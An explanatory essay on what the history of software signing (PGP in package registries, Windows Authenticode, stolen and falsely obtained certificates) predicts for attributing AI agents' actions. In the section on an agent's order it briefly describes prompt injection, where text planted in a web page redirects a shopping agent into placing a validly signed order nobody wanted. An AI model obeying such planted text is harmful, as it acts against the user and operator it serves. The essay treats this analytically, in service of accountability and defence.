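# What the spread of software signing predicts for attributing AI agents' actions

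## What a signature proves, and what attributing an agent's action requires

Software signing lets people check who released a program. The publisher signs each release by attaching a signature, a short piece of data made with a secret key, and anyone who downloads the release can check whether the signature matches it. A newer practice, build attestation, adds a signed record of where and how the program was built. Both have existed for years but have spread slowly and unevenly.

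AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending requests, buying things or publishing code, with little or no human approval of each step. Someone on the receiving end of an action may want to know which agent took it and which person or organisation is responsible for it. Attribution means establishing this from evidence. Several current attribution schemes borrow tools from software signing, so the history of software signing may help predict how they will fare.

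### How signing works

A developer releases version 2.1 of a program for resizing photographs, and a user who has never met her downloads it. Before her first release, her computer generated two linked keys, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she gives to anyone. To sign the release, her software reduces the program file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The user's computer then uses the public key to check the signature against the file. If anyone has changed even one byte of the file since the developer signed it, the check fails. Nobody without the private key has a practical way to make a signature that passes.

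If the user copies the public key from the same web page as the program, an attacker who can replace the program can replace the key too. Certificates address this problem. An authority, typically a company whose own public key comes with the user's operating system, checks something about the developer and then signs a statement that the public key belongs to that developer. The user then has to trust the authority instead of the web page.

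Keys can also be stolen. When that happens, the authority can revoke the certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should rely on it any longer. The notice helps only users whose computers check for it, and it leaves open whether to trust anything signed earlier. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a signature that has been verified keeps its "Verified" badge even if the owner later revokes the key, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. This policy preserves the record of old signatures, but it also preserves the badge on anything a thief signed and GitHub verified before anyone noticed the theft.

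Signing can fail even when no one has stolen a key. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) lists eight kinds of failure, including signing with the wrong key, signing the wrong file and letting a key expire. A user who finds no key has nothing to check, and the paper points out that she also cannot tell whether the developer never made one, forgot to publish it, or put it somewhere she did not think to look.

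An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software, most often about its provenance, meaning which source code it came from and which automated workflow built it. The build service usually signs a provenance attestation, so the user gets information that the developer's own signature could not provide. A transparency log is a public record of signatures or certificates that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. A developer who monitors the log can notice a release in her name that she never made, but the log does not stop a thief from using a stolen key.

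### From a signature to someone who answers

Suppose the photo program turns out to steal passwords. The user has a valid signature. To get from there to somebody who answers for the damage, six things have to hold:

1. The file matches the signature.
2. The key belongs to a named identity.
3. That identity belongs to a real party, a person or company that somebody could find.
4. That party authorised the act.
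5. Someone can make that party answer for it.
6. Somebody actually checks, and acts on the result.

Cryptography proves that a signature matches a file. It only partly establishes whose key made the signature, because it shows that the authority signed the certificate but not that the authority was honest and careful. Confirming that the name belongs to a real party takes passports, company registers and phone calls. An email address or account name can be a valid identity in a certificate even if it can't be traced to anyone.

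A signature is most easily over-read as proof of authorisation. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, not that the developer did or that she meant to. Whether she can be held accountable depends on courts, contracts, her reputation and an app store's power to remove her. The signature is useful evidence for all of these, but it doesn't help if she is beyond their reach. Whether signatures get checked depends on users and their software, and a whole community can sign diligently while hardly anyone verifies.

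Even an anonymous developer's signature is useful, because it shows that version 2.1 came from the holder of the same key as version 2.0. That may be enough for someone worried about a tampered download, but it is little help to someone who wants compensation.

### The same steps for an agent's order

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to buy a replacement filter for her coffee machine for no more than 30 euros. The assistant sends a signed order to a shop. Who can the shop identify from the signature?

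The action could be attributed to any of four candidates, which are easy to confuse. The model is the trained AI system. It may be running in many other sessions at the same time, so its name identifies at most the company that trained it. The instance is this one running session, with its own instructions, tools and history. An investigator would look in its log to find out why the order went out. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and usually holds its keys. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the woman with the coffee machine. The operator and principal are the same party when a firm runs a purchasing agent for its own account, but they are usually different with a consumer assistant. Only an operator or a principal can pay a refund or appear in court.

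Matching the order to its signature works the same way as it does for a program file. The key probably belongs to the operator, which may use it to sign for every customer's agent, so the shop gets the operator's name. Tracing that name to a real company should be no harder than it is for a software publisher.

Authorisation is much harder. The developer decides once to release and signs once, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions from a single loosely worded request. A web page that the agent reads may also contain text planted to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. The shop would then hold a valid signature on an order that neither the operator nor the user wanted, although nobody had stolen a key. A delegation credential, a signed token in which a named principal allows an agent to do certain things for a certain time, solves part of this problem. It could show that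 the user allowed purchases up to 30 euros, but not that she wanted this filter.

The US standards agency NIST treats much of this as unsettled. In the agency's draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifying an agent, authenticating it, authorising it, delegating a user's authority to it and logging what it does. They ask the public how to bind an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. Their first project would cover agents inside an enterprise that controls both the agents and the systems they access. For now, it would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, which are the kind the shop deals with.

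Signature checks can also fail when a system accepts missing signatures. In Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), engineers at the software company describe a system for signing agent cards, the documents that describe one agent to another. A signature made at build time shows which code repository and workflow produced the card. A second check, at run time, shows that the card matches the program presenting it. Neither shows that the agent has the skills listed on the card, as the engineers point out. With enforcement switched on, the system rejects a card whose build signature fails, but it still accepts a card with no build signature, so that teams can move over gradually. That is a sensible way to introduce a new requirement, but it lets an attacker who manages to replace a card get past the build check by leaving the signature off.

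### Labels on commits

Code written by agents shows the difference between a label and evidence, because much of it is public and the usual label is free text. Most programmers keep their code in Git, which records a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit contains a set of changes, a message, a date and the names of an author and a committer. Git takes those names from settings on the user's own machine. According to its manual, the name can be almost any text and "has no effect on authentication", so anyone can enter a colleague's name or "Copilot".

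One developer forged a commit by GitHub's Copilot coding agent (safnet, 2025). The developer copied the committer details from one of the agent's real commits into a commit made by hand, and GitHub displayed it as Copilot's work. The forgery lacked the green "Verified" badge that GitHub gives to signed commits, but the agent could not sign its real commits at the time either, so readers could not use a missing badge to identify the forgery. The developer had to switch off a rule requiring signatures before accepting the agent's real work.

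Signing lets readers test the label, if the project requires signatures. A repository's administrators can block every commit without a verified signature. If they don't, according to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, an unsigned commit shows no status unless its author or committer has opted into "vigilant mode", which flags it as unverified. Vigilant mode also has a "Partially verified" status for commits signed by one person but listing another as author, since the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

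Each commit by GitHub's Copilot agent now names Copilot as author and the human who set the task as co-author. In March, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each commit also links to the log of its session. In April, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the agent signs every commit. A single commit therefore identifies the agent, the principal and the instance, and a reader can check that it came from the agent. GitHub is well placed to vouch for this because it runs the agent on its own servers and knows which account started the task, though this doesn't establish that the account belongs to a person who can be found.

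Agents that run on a developer's own machine generally leave only text to show their involvement. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that agents usually add themselves in a "Co-authored-by" trailer, a line at the end of the commit message, while the user remains the author. Less often, the agent appears as the author, and some agents leave no mark. As of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code adds a trailer by default that names the model in use, plus a link to the session when the user works through the web or by remote control. Users can reword the trailer or remove both. Users of the coding agent Codex can also turn off its trailer by setting the text to an empty string, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Such a trailer identifies the model and sometimes the instance, but the reader still has to rely on the author field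 to identify the principal.

These labels sometimes appear when no agent was used and are sometimes missing when one was. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that in 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits whose authors had not used Copilot, and that the company reversed the change in version 1.119 after complaints. Missing labels are harder to count, because counting them requires some other evidence that an agent was used. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent label on any of its commits. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, the contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocomplete, and the available evidence does not settle who was right.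 *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that labels can also be lost later, since the trailers may not survive when a project squashes several commits into one.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether agents' commits can be identified without their labels, using commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the labels (which they call "signatures", though no cryptography is involved) and trained detectors to tell the agents' commits from the humans'. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector scored the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But because agents made only about 6% of the commits, only a third of those it flagged were actually the agents'. The detectors relied mostly on the size of the change and the length of the commit message, which was typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. A developer who wanted to hide an agent's work could presumably shorten the message.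 Horikawa and colleagues conclude that label counts give a lower bound on agents' activity, and that the tools should record attribution when the commit is made.

Some projects have instead made a rule that a human contributor is accountable for the code, whichever model wrote it. Under the Linux kernel's rule, quoted in Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, an "Assisted-by" line names the agent and the model version. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. Fedora, another Linux project, also holds the contributor fully accountable. Both lines are plain text that anyone could type, so they are no better as evidence than the author field. But the rule already assigns accountability, so the project only needs to know who the contributor is.

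## PGP signatures in public package registries

Most programs include code that their developers downloaded from a package registry, a public site where people publish components for others to reuse. Java developers use Maven Central, and Python developers use PyPI, the Python Package Index. For years, maintainers who signed their packages on these registries used PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a 1990s program for encrypting and signing email. Each maintainer creates and publishes her own PGP key without needing a certificate from an authority, so anyone can sign for free, but users have to work out whose key it is.

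### How maintainers sign and users check

Maven Central requires PGP signatures. *GPG*, a guide from Sonatype, the company that runs the registry, explains how a maintainer makes them. She first creates a pair of keys with GnuPG, a free version of PGP. She enters her name and email address, which GnuPG does not verify, and the key expires after two years unless she chooses otherwise. A second command signs a file and writes the signature to a separate file, which she uploads with the package. She then sends her public key to a key server, a public database where anyone can publish a key under a name. When the key expires, she can extend it, but she has to send it to the key server again.

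A user who wants to check the package downloads the file and its signature, fetches the matching key from a key server, and runs GnuPG. If the signature matches, GnuPG reports a good signature and displays the name and email address that the maintainer entered when creating the key. However, an impostor could create a key with the same name and address. PGP addresses this with the web of trust, in which people sign each other's keys to confirm who owns them, so a user who trusts one key has some reason to trust the keys its owner has signed. Without such a chain, the user has to confirm the key another way, for instance by finding it on the maintainer's website.

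Any of these steps can go wrong. Schorlemmer and colleagues list eight failures. Besides the wrong files and the wrong, expired or missing keys mentioned earlier, these include keys that the maintainer has revoked and, in rare cases, expired signatures.

### Usability research since 1999

Research on why people struggle with PGP began with email. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested PGP 5.0, which they chose because its interface was good by consumer software standards. Twelve experienced email users played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted message. They had 90 minutes and the manuals. Only four succeeded, and three accidentally sent the itinerary unencrypted. Eleven worked out how to encrypt something, but seven of them used their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't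 read the message. Another participant made a new key pair for each colleague.

Most of these failures concern encryption, which packages don't need. Everyone who managed to send an encrypted message also signed it. But the participants' trouble with other people's keys is relevant to checking packages. Eight participants fetched their colleagues' keys from a key server, but only three of them wondered whether to trust those keys, and none used the labels PGP provides for this purpose. Whitten and Tygar could not tell whether participants who received a signed message paid attention to the result of the signature check.

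Sheng and colleagues found in a pilot study that PGP 9 still had problems, particularly with verifying keys and signing, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). In a 2015 study, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, pairs of people tried to exchange messages using Mailvelope, a newer PGP tool. BuzzFeed News reported that nine pairs failed, and that only one of those nine managed to exchange public keys. One participant said that in real life they would have given up and called.

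Package maintainers are programmers, so these results may not carry over. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* makes this objection and adds that the earlier studies looked only at tools that leave users to manage their own keys. But people in industry also reported key management as a problem, more often than any other, in interviews for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024). One interviewee said that signing by earlier teams had been of little use because of how they managed private keys and made public keys available.

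Maven Central and PyPI both used PGP, but their signing rates were very different. If difficult tools were the main obstacle to signing, the rates should have been similar.

### Signing in four registries

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared these two registries with Docker Hub, which distributes container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run), and Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, while PyPI was discouraging them. Docker Hub made signing optional but built its own signing tool, Docker Content Trust, into its software. Hugging Face let developers sign their Git commits but had no stated policy on signing.

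The study started from every package it could list and kept those with at least five versions between January 2015 and December 2023, to follow changes over time. For Docker Hub it counted tags, which label versions of an image, and for Hugging Face it counted commits. This filter removed about two thirds of PyPI's packages and nine tenths of Docker Hub's, so the results describe packages that people kept updating. For Maven Central, where nearly every file has a signature to download and check, the study used a random sample.

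| | Maven Central | PyPI | Docker Hub | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What maintainers sign | Package files | Package files | Image tags | Git commits |
| Packages measured | 49,959 | 205,513 | 91,719 | 128,338 |
| Signed, 2023 | 97.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Valid share of signatures, 2023 | 72.9% | 48.4% | 100% | 23.9% |
| Valid share of signatures, 2015–2023 | 68.5% | 50.2% | 100% | 20.2% |

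Maven Central falls short of 100% because it doesn't require signatures for the packages it takes in from other Java registries. PyPI's figure for 2023 includes the months after it stopped accepting signatures, but its signed share over all nine years was only 1.2%.

In 2023, about 71% of new files on Maven Central had a signature that a user could verify, compared with about 0.1% on PyPI. These figures are the share of files that were signed multiplied by the share of signatures that were valid. Even on Maven Central, where signing is compulsory, a user who insisted on a valid signature would have had to reject more than a quarter of new files.

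Problems with keys caused nearly all the failures. At Maven Central in 2023, 15.0% of signatures had an expired key, 7.3% had a key that was missing from the key servers, and 4.2% had an unusable key. Only 0.2% of signatures were themselves faulty. On PyPI the most common problems were missing keys (23.4%) and revoked keys (18.5%). Weak cryptography was rare, since most signatures used key lengths that meet current US government guidance.

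Key servers are part of the problem. Schorlemmer and colleagues tried eight and found that only four worked reliably. MIT's server often timed out, yet Sonatype's instructions still list it among the three that Maven Central supports.

The study counted a key as expired if its expiry date had passed when the researchers checked, even if the key was valid when the maintainer signed. This standard is harsh on old releases, but a user who checks today gets the same warning. Upgrading seldom helps, because only 26.7% of the Maven Central cases and 8.0% of the PyPI cases had a newer version with an unexpired signature.

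Other signatures were never valid. Among files whose key eventually expired, maintainers signed 16.8% on Maven Central and 11.4% on PyPI after the expiry date. Some of them may have extended the key on their own computers and forgotten to send the new version to a key server, so they would see a working key while everyone else would see an expired one.

Docker Hub's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because its tool makes the signature, manages the keys and won't upload a signature that fails. The researchers could therefore observe only whether a signature existed. Preventing bad signatures is still an advantage of such a tool, but users have to trust the service that holds the cryptographic material.

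Hugging Face also keeps its users' public keys, but it doesn't publish them and declined the researchers' request for access. The researchers had to rely on the "verified" marks on its website and couldn't find out why three quarters of the signatures failed. A model's history can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a valid signature on one commit doesn't cover the whole model.

Once a package has a signature, later releases are much more likely to have one. On PyPI, 1.25% of all files had signatures, compared with 42.6% of files from packages with an earlier signature. The corresponding shares were 2.5% and 88.3% on Docker Hub, and 0.07% and 15.1% on Hugging Face. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the effort of getting started is a major barrier. That is plausible, since a maintainer who has set up automatic signing needs to do little more. But the same pattern would appear if some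 maintainers cared about signing and others didn't, even if the first signature took no effort. The data can't separate these explanations, so they don't show whether helping maintainers with a first signature would lead them to keep signing.

### Registry policy and outside events

Schorlemmer and colleagues expected maintainers to sign more after a well-publicised attack or new official advice. They listed six attacks, three US government actions (including Executive Order 14028, on the security of software) and three new standards. None of the twelve had a visible effect on how much maintainers signed or how well. In April 2019, a break-in at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there barely changed. The attack on the software company SolarWinds in December 2020, one of the largest of its kind, had no discernible effect on any of the registries.

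The changes that did occur in signing rates followed decisions by the registries. PyPI's rate fell after March 2018, when it removed signatures from its web pages. Docker Hub's rose in early 2020, some months after a redesign that made tags more prominent. That link is a guess, because the redesign wasn't a signing policy. By 2023, Docker Hub's rate was back to 1.0%.

The study is a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers compared existing situations and did not assign maintainers to registries at random. They used graphs of one sample to choose which events to test, then tested four on the final data: PyPI's change, Docker Hub's redesign, the Docker Hub break-in and SolarWinds. For the other ten outside events, "no effect" means only that the researchers saw no effect on a graph.

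The tests compared daily signing rates in the six months before and after each event. A difference counted as significant only if its p-value, corrected for running several tests, was below 0.01. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed.) The p-value for SolarWinds was 0.021 on both Maven Central and Docker Hub, which is above that threshold but below the more common one of 0.05.

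One result in the study suggests that the strict threshold was sensible. PyPI's change of March 2018 also had a "significant" effect on Docker Hub (p = 0.005), though people who sign container images had no obvious reason to respond to the layout of a Python website. More likely, signing rates drift, and the before-and-after test picks up the drift. This spurious effect (0.149) was slightly larger than the two SolarWinds effects (0.144 and 0.122), which supports reading those as noise. It also makes the effect of PyPI's change on PyPI itself (0.228) less certain than its p-value suggests. The effect of Docker Hub's redesign (0.392) is easier to distinguish from drift.

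The six-month window is also too short to capture slower effects. An attack might lead a registry to change its rules or build better tools two or three years later, and the study would attribute the resulting signatures to registry policy rather than to the attack. So it is reasonable to conclude that news of attacks doesn't directly prompt maintainers to sign their packages, but the study wasn't designed to test whether attacks affect signing by changing what registries do.

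The best evidence that policy affects signing is the gap between Maven Central, which requires signatures, and PyPI, which doesn't. The gap is large enough that it needs no significance test. But Maven Central's rule predates the study's data by ten years, so signing rates before and after the rule can't be compared, and Java and Python developers may differ in other ways. A registry that refuses unsigned packages will end up with signed ones, but the study can't show how many maintainers would have left PyPI under the same rule. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that the requirement doesn't seem to have made Maven Central less popular, and they recommend that other registries adopt one. They also predict that a registry with both a requirement and a dedicated tool would get many high-quality signatures, but none of the four registries they studied had tried both.

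### How PyPI dropped PGP

PyPI's administrators had doubted the value of PGP for years before they removed it. In May 2016, when about 4% of uploads had signatures, one of the administrators, Donald Stufft, proposed on a Python packaging mailing list that PyPI drop it. He knew package authors who saw no value in signing but did it anyway because of "a vague notion that they should do it" (quoted in Coghlan's reply, *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, 2016).

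Stufft mainly argued that almost nobody checked PGP signatures. The standard Python installer, pip, ignored them. Stufft knew of only one tool that checked them, uscan, which volunteers at the Linux distribution Debian use to fetch new versions of software. But he wrote that when a check failed, it was not unusual for Debian's volunteers to turn off checking for that project or accept the new key without question. In the same exchange, Warsaw (2016) liked the feature but didn't know how many Debian packages used it.

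Stufft also asked how a user could tell that a new key was legitimate. If his key were stolen, or a colleague took over the releases, Debian would need a way to confirm the new key without simply trusting whatever PyPI displayed. Barry Warsaw answered that uscan would flag the change and he would then have to investigate it himself, which he thought acceptable because keys rarely change. That may be acceptable for a volunteer who maintains a few packages, but it is a lot to ask of someone whose program depends on hundreds.

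PyPI kept PGP for another seven years, though it hid the signatures from its web pages in 2018. It ended support in May 2023, after an audit by the security engineer William Woodruff. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures over three years. About 30% of the keys weren't on any major key server, and nearly half of the rest failed for other reasons, such as having expired. Only 36% of the keys could support a meaningful check, by which Stufft meant that the signature was valid, the key hadn't expired, and the key carried information linking it to an identity. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

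This 36% is lower than the 48.4% that Schorlemmer and colleagues found for 2023, but the audit counted keys, while the study counted signatures. A maintainer who signs often with a good key therefore raises the study's figure much more than the audit's.

PyPI then began silently discarding new signatures, though uploads that included them still succeeded. Coghlan had suggested much the same in 2016, but he also wanted PyPI to email maintainers to explain why their signatures had disappeared.

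Some developers objected to the removal in the discussion thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* (2023). One argued that few people used signatures partly because PyPI had repeatedly hinted that it would drop them. The OpenStack project, which makes cloud-computing software, had responded to those hints by publishing its signatures on a separate site. Another developer pointed out that a user who had carefully verified a few maintainers' keys had lost something useful, no matter how few other people signed. Paul Barker (2023), a developer, agreed that the old system had major problems but thought PyPI should have kept it until a replacement was ready. PyPI later added a replacement, attestations made without long-term keys.

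The first objection is partly right. PyPI discouraged signing and then cited the lack of signatures as a reason to end it, so the 0.3% figure doesn't measure how many maintainers would have signed with encouragement. But the objection doesn't explain why most of the keys belonging to maintainers who chose to sign were unusable. More signatures also wouldn't have helped much while pip ignored them all.

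### Docker Hub, Hugging Face and Maven Central since the study

Docker Hub had the best signatures of the four registries, but hardly anyone checked them. Checking was off by default, and an ordinary download never contacted the signature service. In July 2025, Docker (2025) announced it would begin retiring Docker Content Trust. Fewer than 0.05% of downloads used it, and volunteers no longer maintained its underlying software.

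The retirement mainly affected the few users who had turned signature checking on. In August 2025, the certificates behind the signatures on Docker's own official images began to expire. Users' computers never fetched new ones, so downloads started to fail for anyone with checking on, while everyone else's kept working. Docker advised the affected users to fix the problem by turning checking off.

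In June 2026, Docker set 8 December 2026 as the date for shutting the service down completely. It recommends two newer signing tools, Cosign and Notation, but it can't convert the old signatures, so publishers have to sign their images again. It also suggests that users request images by hash, which guarantees that they get exactly the file they asked for. A hash doesn't identify the file's publisher, so users who switch to hashes alone lose attribution.

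The available record shows less change at Hugging Face. In April 2024 it still had no stated policy on signing. Its 2023 signing rate of 0.1% is what one might expect from a registry that neither asks for signatures nor makes them easy to check.

Maven Central still requires a PGP signature on every file. Since January 2025, it has also accepted signatures made with Sigstore, a newer system that spares maintainers from managing a long-term key. Sonatype says in *Sigstore Signature Validation Is Now Available Via The Central Publisher Portal* (2025) that it does not intend to replace PGP, though it might one day require both or let Sigstore take over if enough maintainers adopt it.

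*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found Sigstore signatures on 0.1% of a sample of Maven Central releases in October 2026, and PGP signatures on 99% of the sampled packages. Maven Central requires PGP signatures but not Sigstore ones. This is in some ways a better test of registry policy than the comparison with PyPI, because the registry and its maintainers are the same and only the requirement differs. The test is imperfect because Sigstore support was less than two years old, and a maintainer who already has to sign with PGP may see little point in signing twice.

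The requirement has done less to establish who the signers are. Maven Central's public records name the namespace a package belongs to, roughly the project or company that registered it, but not the person who uploaded a release. The PGP key is the only clue to that person, and keys change. Santos-Grueiro found 57 cases in which a release came with a key that was new to the package and that no routine pattern explained. Thirty were in Apache Software Foundation projects, which publish text files listing their members' keys, and the new key was listed in 29 of them. He could not classify the 27 cases from other projects, because a signature identifies only its key. A new maintainer may have taken over, or somebody else may have gained access. Stufft described this problem in 2016.

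## Windows code signing and stolen keys

PGP left users to work out whose key had signed a package, and hardly anyone checked. On Windows, companies called certificate authorities verify a publisher's identity before it can sign under its own name, and the operating system checks the signature when someone runs a downloaded program. Windows is therefore a better test of what a named signature can achieve. It has also attracted far more determined attackers, who have been signing malware since at least 2003.

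### How Authenticode works

Microsoft introduced its signing system, Authenticode, in 1996. A publisher applies to a certificate authority, which confirms the applicant's legal identity. The authority must also check its own records of rejected applicants and of certificates it revoked for signing malware. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the authority must confirm that the company has a physical place of business and isn't listed as inactive in the company register, and a second employee must review the evidence.

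The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the rules for code signing certificates. According to its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a certificate identifies only the publisher. The certificate authority doesn't examine the publisher's programs.

Once the publisher has a certificate, it signs each program and distributes the signature and certificate with the program. If Windows finds both valid, it shows the user the publisher's name when the program requests administrator rights. Otherwise, it shows the publisher as unknown.

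For ordinary programs, Windows usually warns the user but doesn't refuse to run them. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017) found in *Certified Malware* that users could click through the warning for a program with a broken signature. If the program came from a USB stick and didn't ask for administrator rights, Windows showed no warning.

Antivirus products also took signatures into account, but many checked them badly. Kim and colleagues took five pieces of ransomware and pasted in signatures copied from other programs. The signatures didn't match the files, so any proper check would have rejected them. Yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered copies.

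### Timestamps and revocation

People keep using programs after the publisher's certificate expires, so Authenticode supports timestamps. When a publisher signs a program, the publisher's signing software can send a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. The timestamp shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so Windows keeps accepting the signature after the certificate expires. This avoids the problem at Maven Central, where old signatures fail because their keys have expired.

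Timestamps keep signed malware valid too, even after the stolen certificate expires. The authority therefore has to revoke the certificate and choose the date from which signatures stop counting, often when nobody knows when the key was stolen. Suppose a thief steals a key in March and the authority finds out in September. If it revokes the certificate from September, six months of malware stays valid. If it revokes from January, it also invalidates everything the real publisher has released since then.

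Certificate authorities often set the revocation date too late. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware. For 24% of them, the revocation date was later than the first known abuse, which left 2,792 malicious files with valid signatures. In about 70% of cases, the authority avoided this by invalidating everything the certificate had ever signed.

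Zhao and colleagues found 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities that had signed malware, and only 17.6% of them had been revoked. Since April 2024, the rules have required an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of having "reasonable assurance" that it signed malware. But authorities rarely look for abuse themselves and mostly wait for reports. Even when certificates are revoked, computers may still trust them. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) reports that this happened because of failures in distributing revocations.

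Some certificates can no longer be revoked. By default, Windows requires a revocation notice to be signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Some authorities' policies require them to destroy that key when the intermediate certificate expires, after which they can't sign the notice. Zhao and colleagues call the certificates left behind "ghost certificates". About 39% of the abused but unrevoked certificates they examined fit this description, and the signatures on any timestamped malware signed with them could stay valid indefinitely.

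### Reputation as a reason to sign

PyPI gave maintainers little in return for signing, but Microsoft gave Windows publishers a practical reason to sign. Its SmartScreen filter, which warns users about unfamiliar downloads, keeps a reputation for each program and each certificate, so a publisher's new release can benefit from its earlier ones. Haber (2012) warned in *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates* that publishers who distributed malicious code would lose their certificate's reputation, even if it was an EV certificate.

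In the same post, Microsoft reported that the signed share of downloads, already 73% when it introduced reputation scoring in Internet Explorer 9, had since risen to over 83%. It credited developers with responding to the new incentive. That may be right, but Microsoft had no comparison group, and a few popular programs could have raised the share without many publishers changing their habits.

From about 2013 to about 2019, SmartScreen trusted any file signed with an EV certificate by default, according to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), so publishers could buy a good reputation. Now every certificate has to build up a reputation. Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation* explains that a newly signed program triggers a warning until it has one, though the warning shows the publisher's verified name. An unsigned program also triggers a warning, and the user has to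 choose "Run anyway" to continue.

This is hard on small developers. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, lists a new certificate, a new application and a low number of downloads among the possible triggers for warnings. A niche program may have all three. In *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, a discussion on a programmers' forum, one developer reported that signed programs were still triggering warnings after more than seven weeks. Another said the warnings had stopped after seven months. These are anecdotes, but they show how a developer can pay for a certificate and users can still see warnings.

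### Stolen keys

The best-known theft involved Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and probably built by a state. It included drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies, and the valid signatures helped it get past Windows and antivirus software. One of the companies, Realtek, had signed its own programs with the same certificate before and after the attackers used it. Revoking the certificate from the date on the malware also invalidated the programs that Realtek had signed after that date.

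Kim and colleagues studied whether ordinary criminals did the same. They started with about 70 million files that had triggered Symantec's antivirus software, then removed unsigned files, adware and files with incomplete certificate data. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. This left 189 pieces of malware that had been correctly signed using 111 certificates. They set the threshold high so they could examine every case by hand. The results therefore show how attackers obtained certificates, but not how common signed malware was.

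The researchers had to infer how each certificate had been abused. If it had been used to sign both legitimate programs and malware, they assumed that a real publisher had lost control of it. If it had been used to sign only malware, they assumed that criminals had obtained it from a certificate authority, and they used company directories to tell whether the criminals had impersonated a real company or used a shell company.

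| How attackers used or obtained the certificate | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole the publisher's key | 72 |
| Infected the publisher's development computer | 3 |
| Impersonated a real company or person | 22 |
| Used a shell company | 5 |
| Undetermined | 9 |

This method can misclassify a certificate if the researchers never found the legitimate programs it signed, or if a criminal signed a few harmless ones as cover. Still, stolen keys were clearly the largest group in this sample.

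In the three cases of infected computers, nobody had to steal a key. Malware called Induc inserted itself into programs as developers compiled them, and the developers then signed and released the infected programs. The researchers found Induc on 93,016 machines, of which only 180 belonged to developers using the affected programming tool. The signatures correctly identified the signers, but the signers didn't know the programs contained malware. An agent that places an order because of instructions planted in a malicious web page would produce the same kind of evidence.

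Publishers often didn't know that someone else was using their certificates. Kim and colleagues emailed 23 of them, and of the eight that replied, five had been unaware of the abuse. One said that all its developers had access to the machines holding the keys. Zhao and colleagues later found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless programs after the theft, which suggests that the owners hadn't noticed. Owners have little to monitor, because certificate authorities don't have to publish the certificates they issue and there is no public log of the programs signed with each certificate.

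### Certificates obtained under false names

Criminals can also apply for certificates themselves. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four leading underground vendors of Authenticode certificates. According to OWASP's slides about the research, *Black Market of Code signings certs*, the vendors appeared to get the certificates directly from certificate authorities, probably by using shell companies or impersonating real companies.

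Obtaining certificates under a false identity may now be more common than stealing keys. Among certificates that had signed malware, Zhao and colleagues attributed 238 to stolen keys and 298 to false identities, of which 184 were stolen and 114 were fake. In the 2017 study, stolen keys had outnumbered false identities by more than two to one. But the newer classification relies on the reasons authorities give for revoking certificates, and 11,261 certificates had no usable reason. The difference may arise because authorities recognise fraudulent applications more easily than thefts.

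An impostor can get several certificates from one false identity by varying the name slightly. Zhao and colleagues found applicants who changed an abbreviation, replaced a capital "I" with a lowercase "l", or inserted a character that looks like an ordinary space. The rules forbid an authority from issuing new certificates to anyone it has found to be signing malware intentionally, but the authority can only apply this rule if it recognises the applicant. In one case, the authority Sectigo revoked two certificates and then issued 16 more to the same attacker under fake identities.

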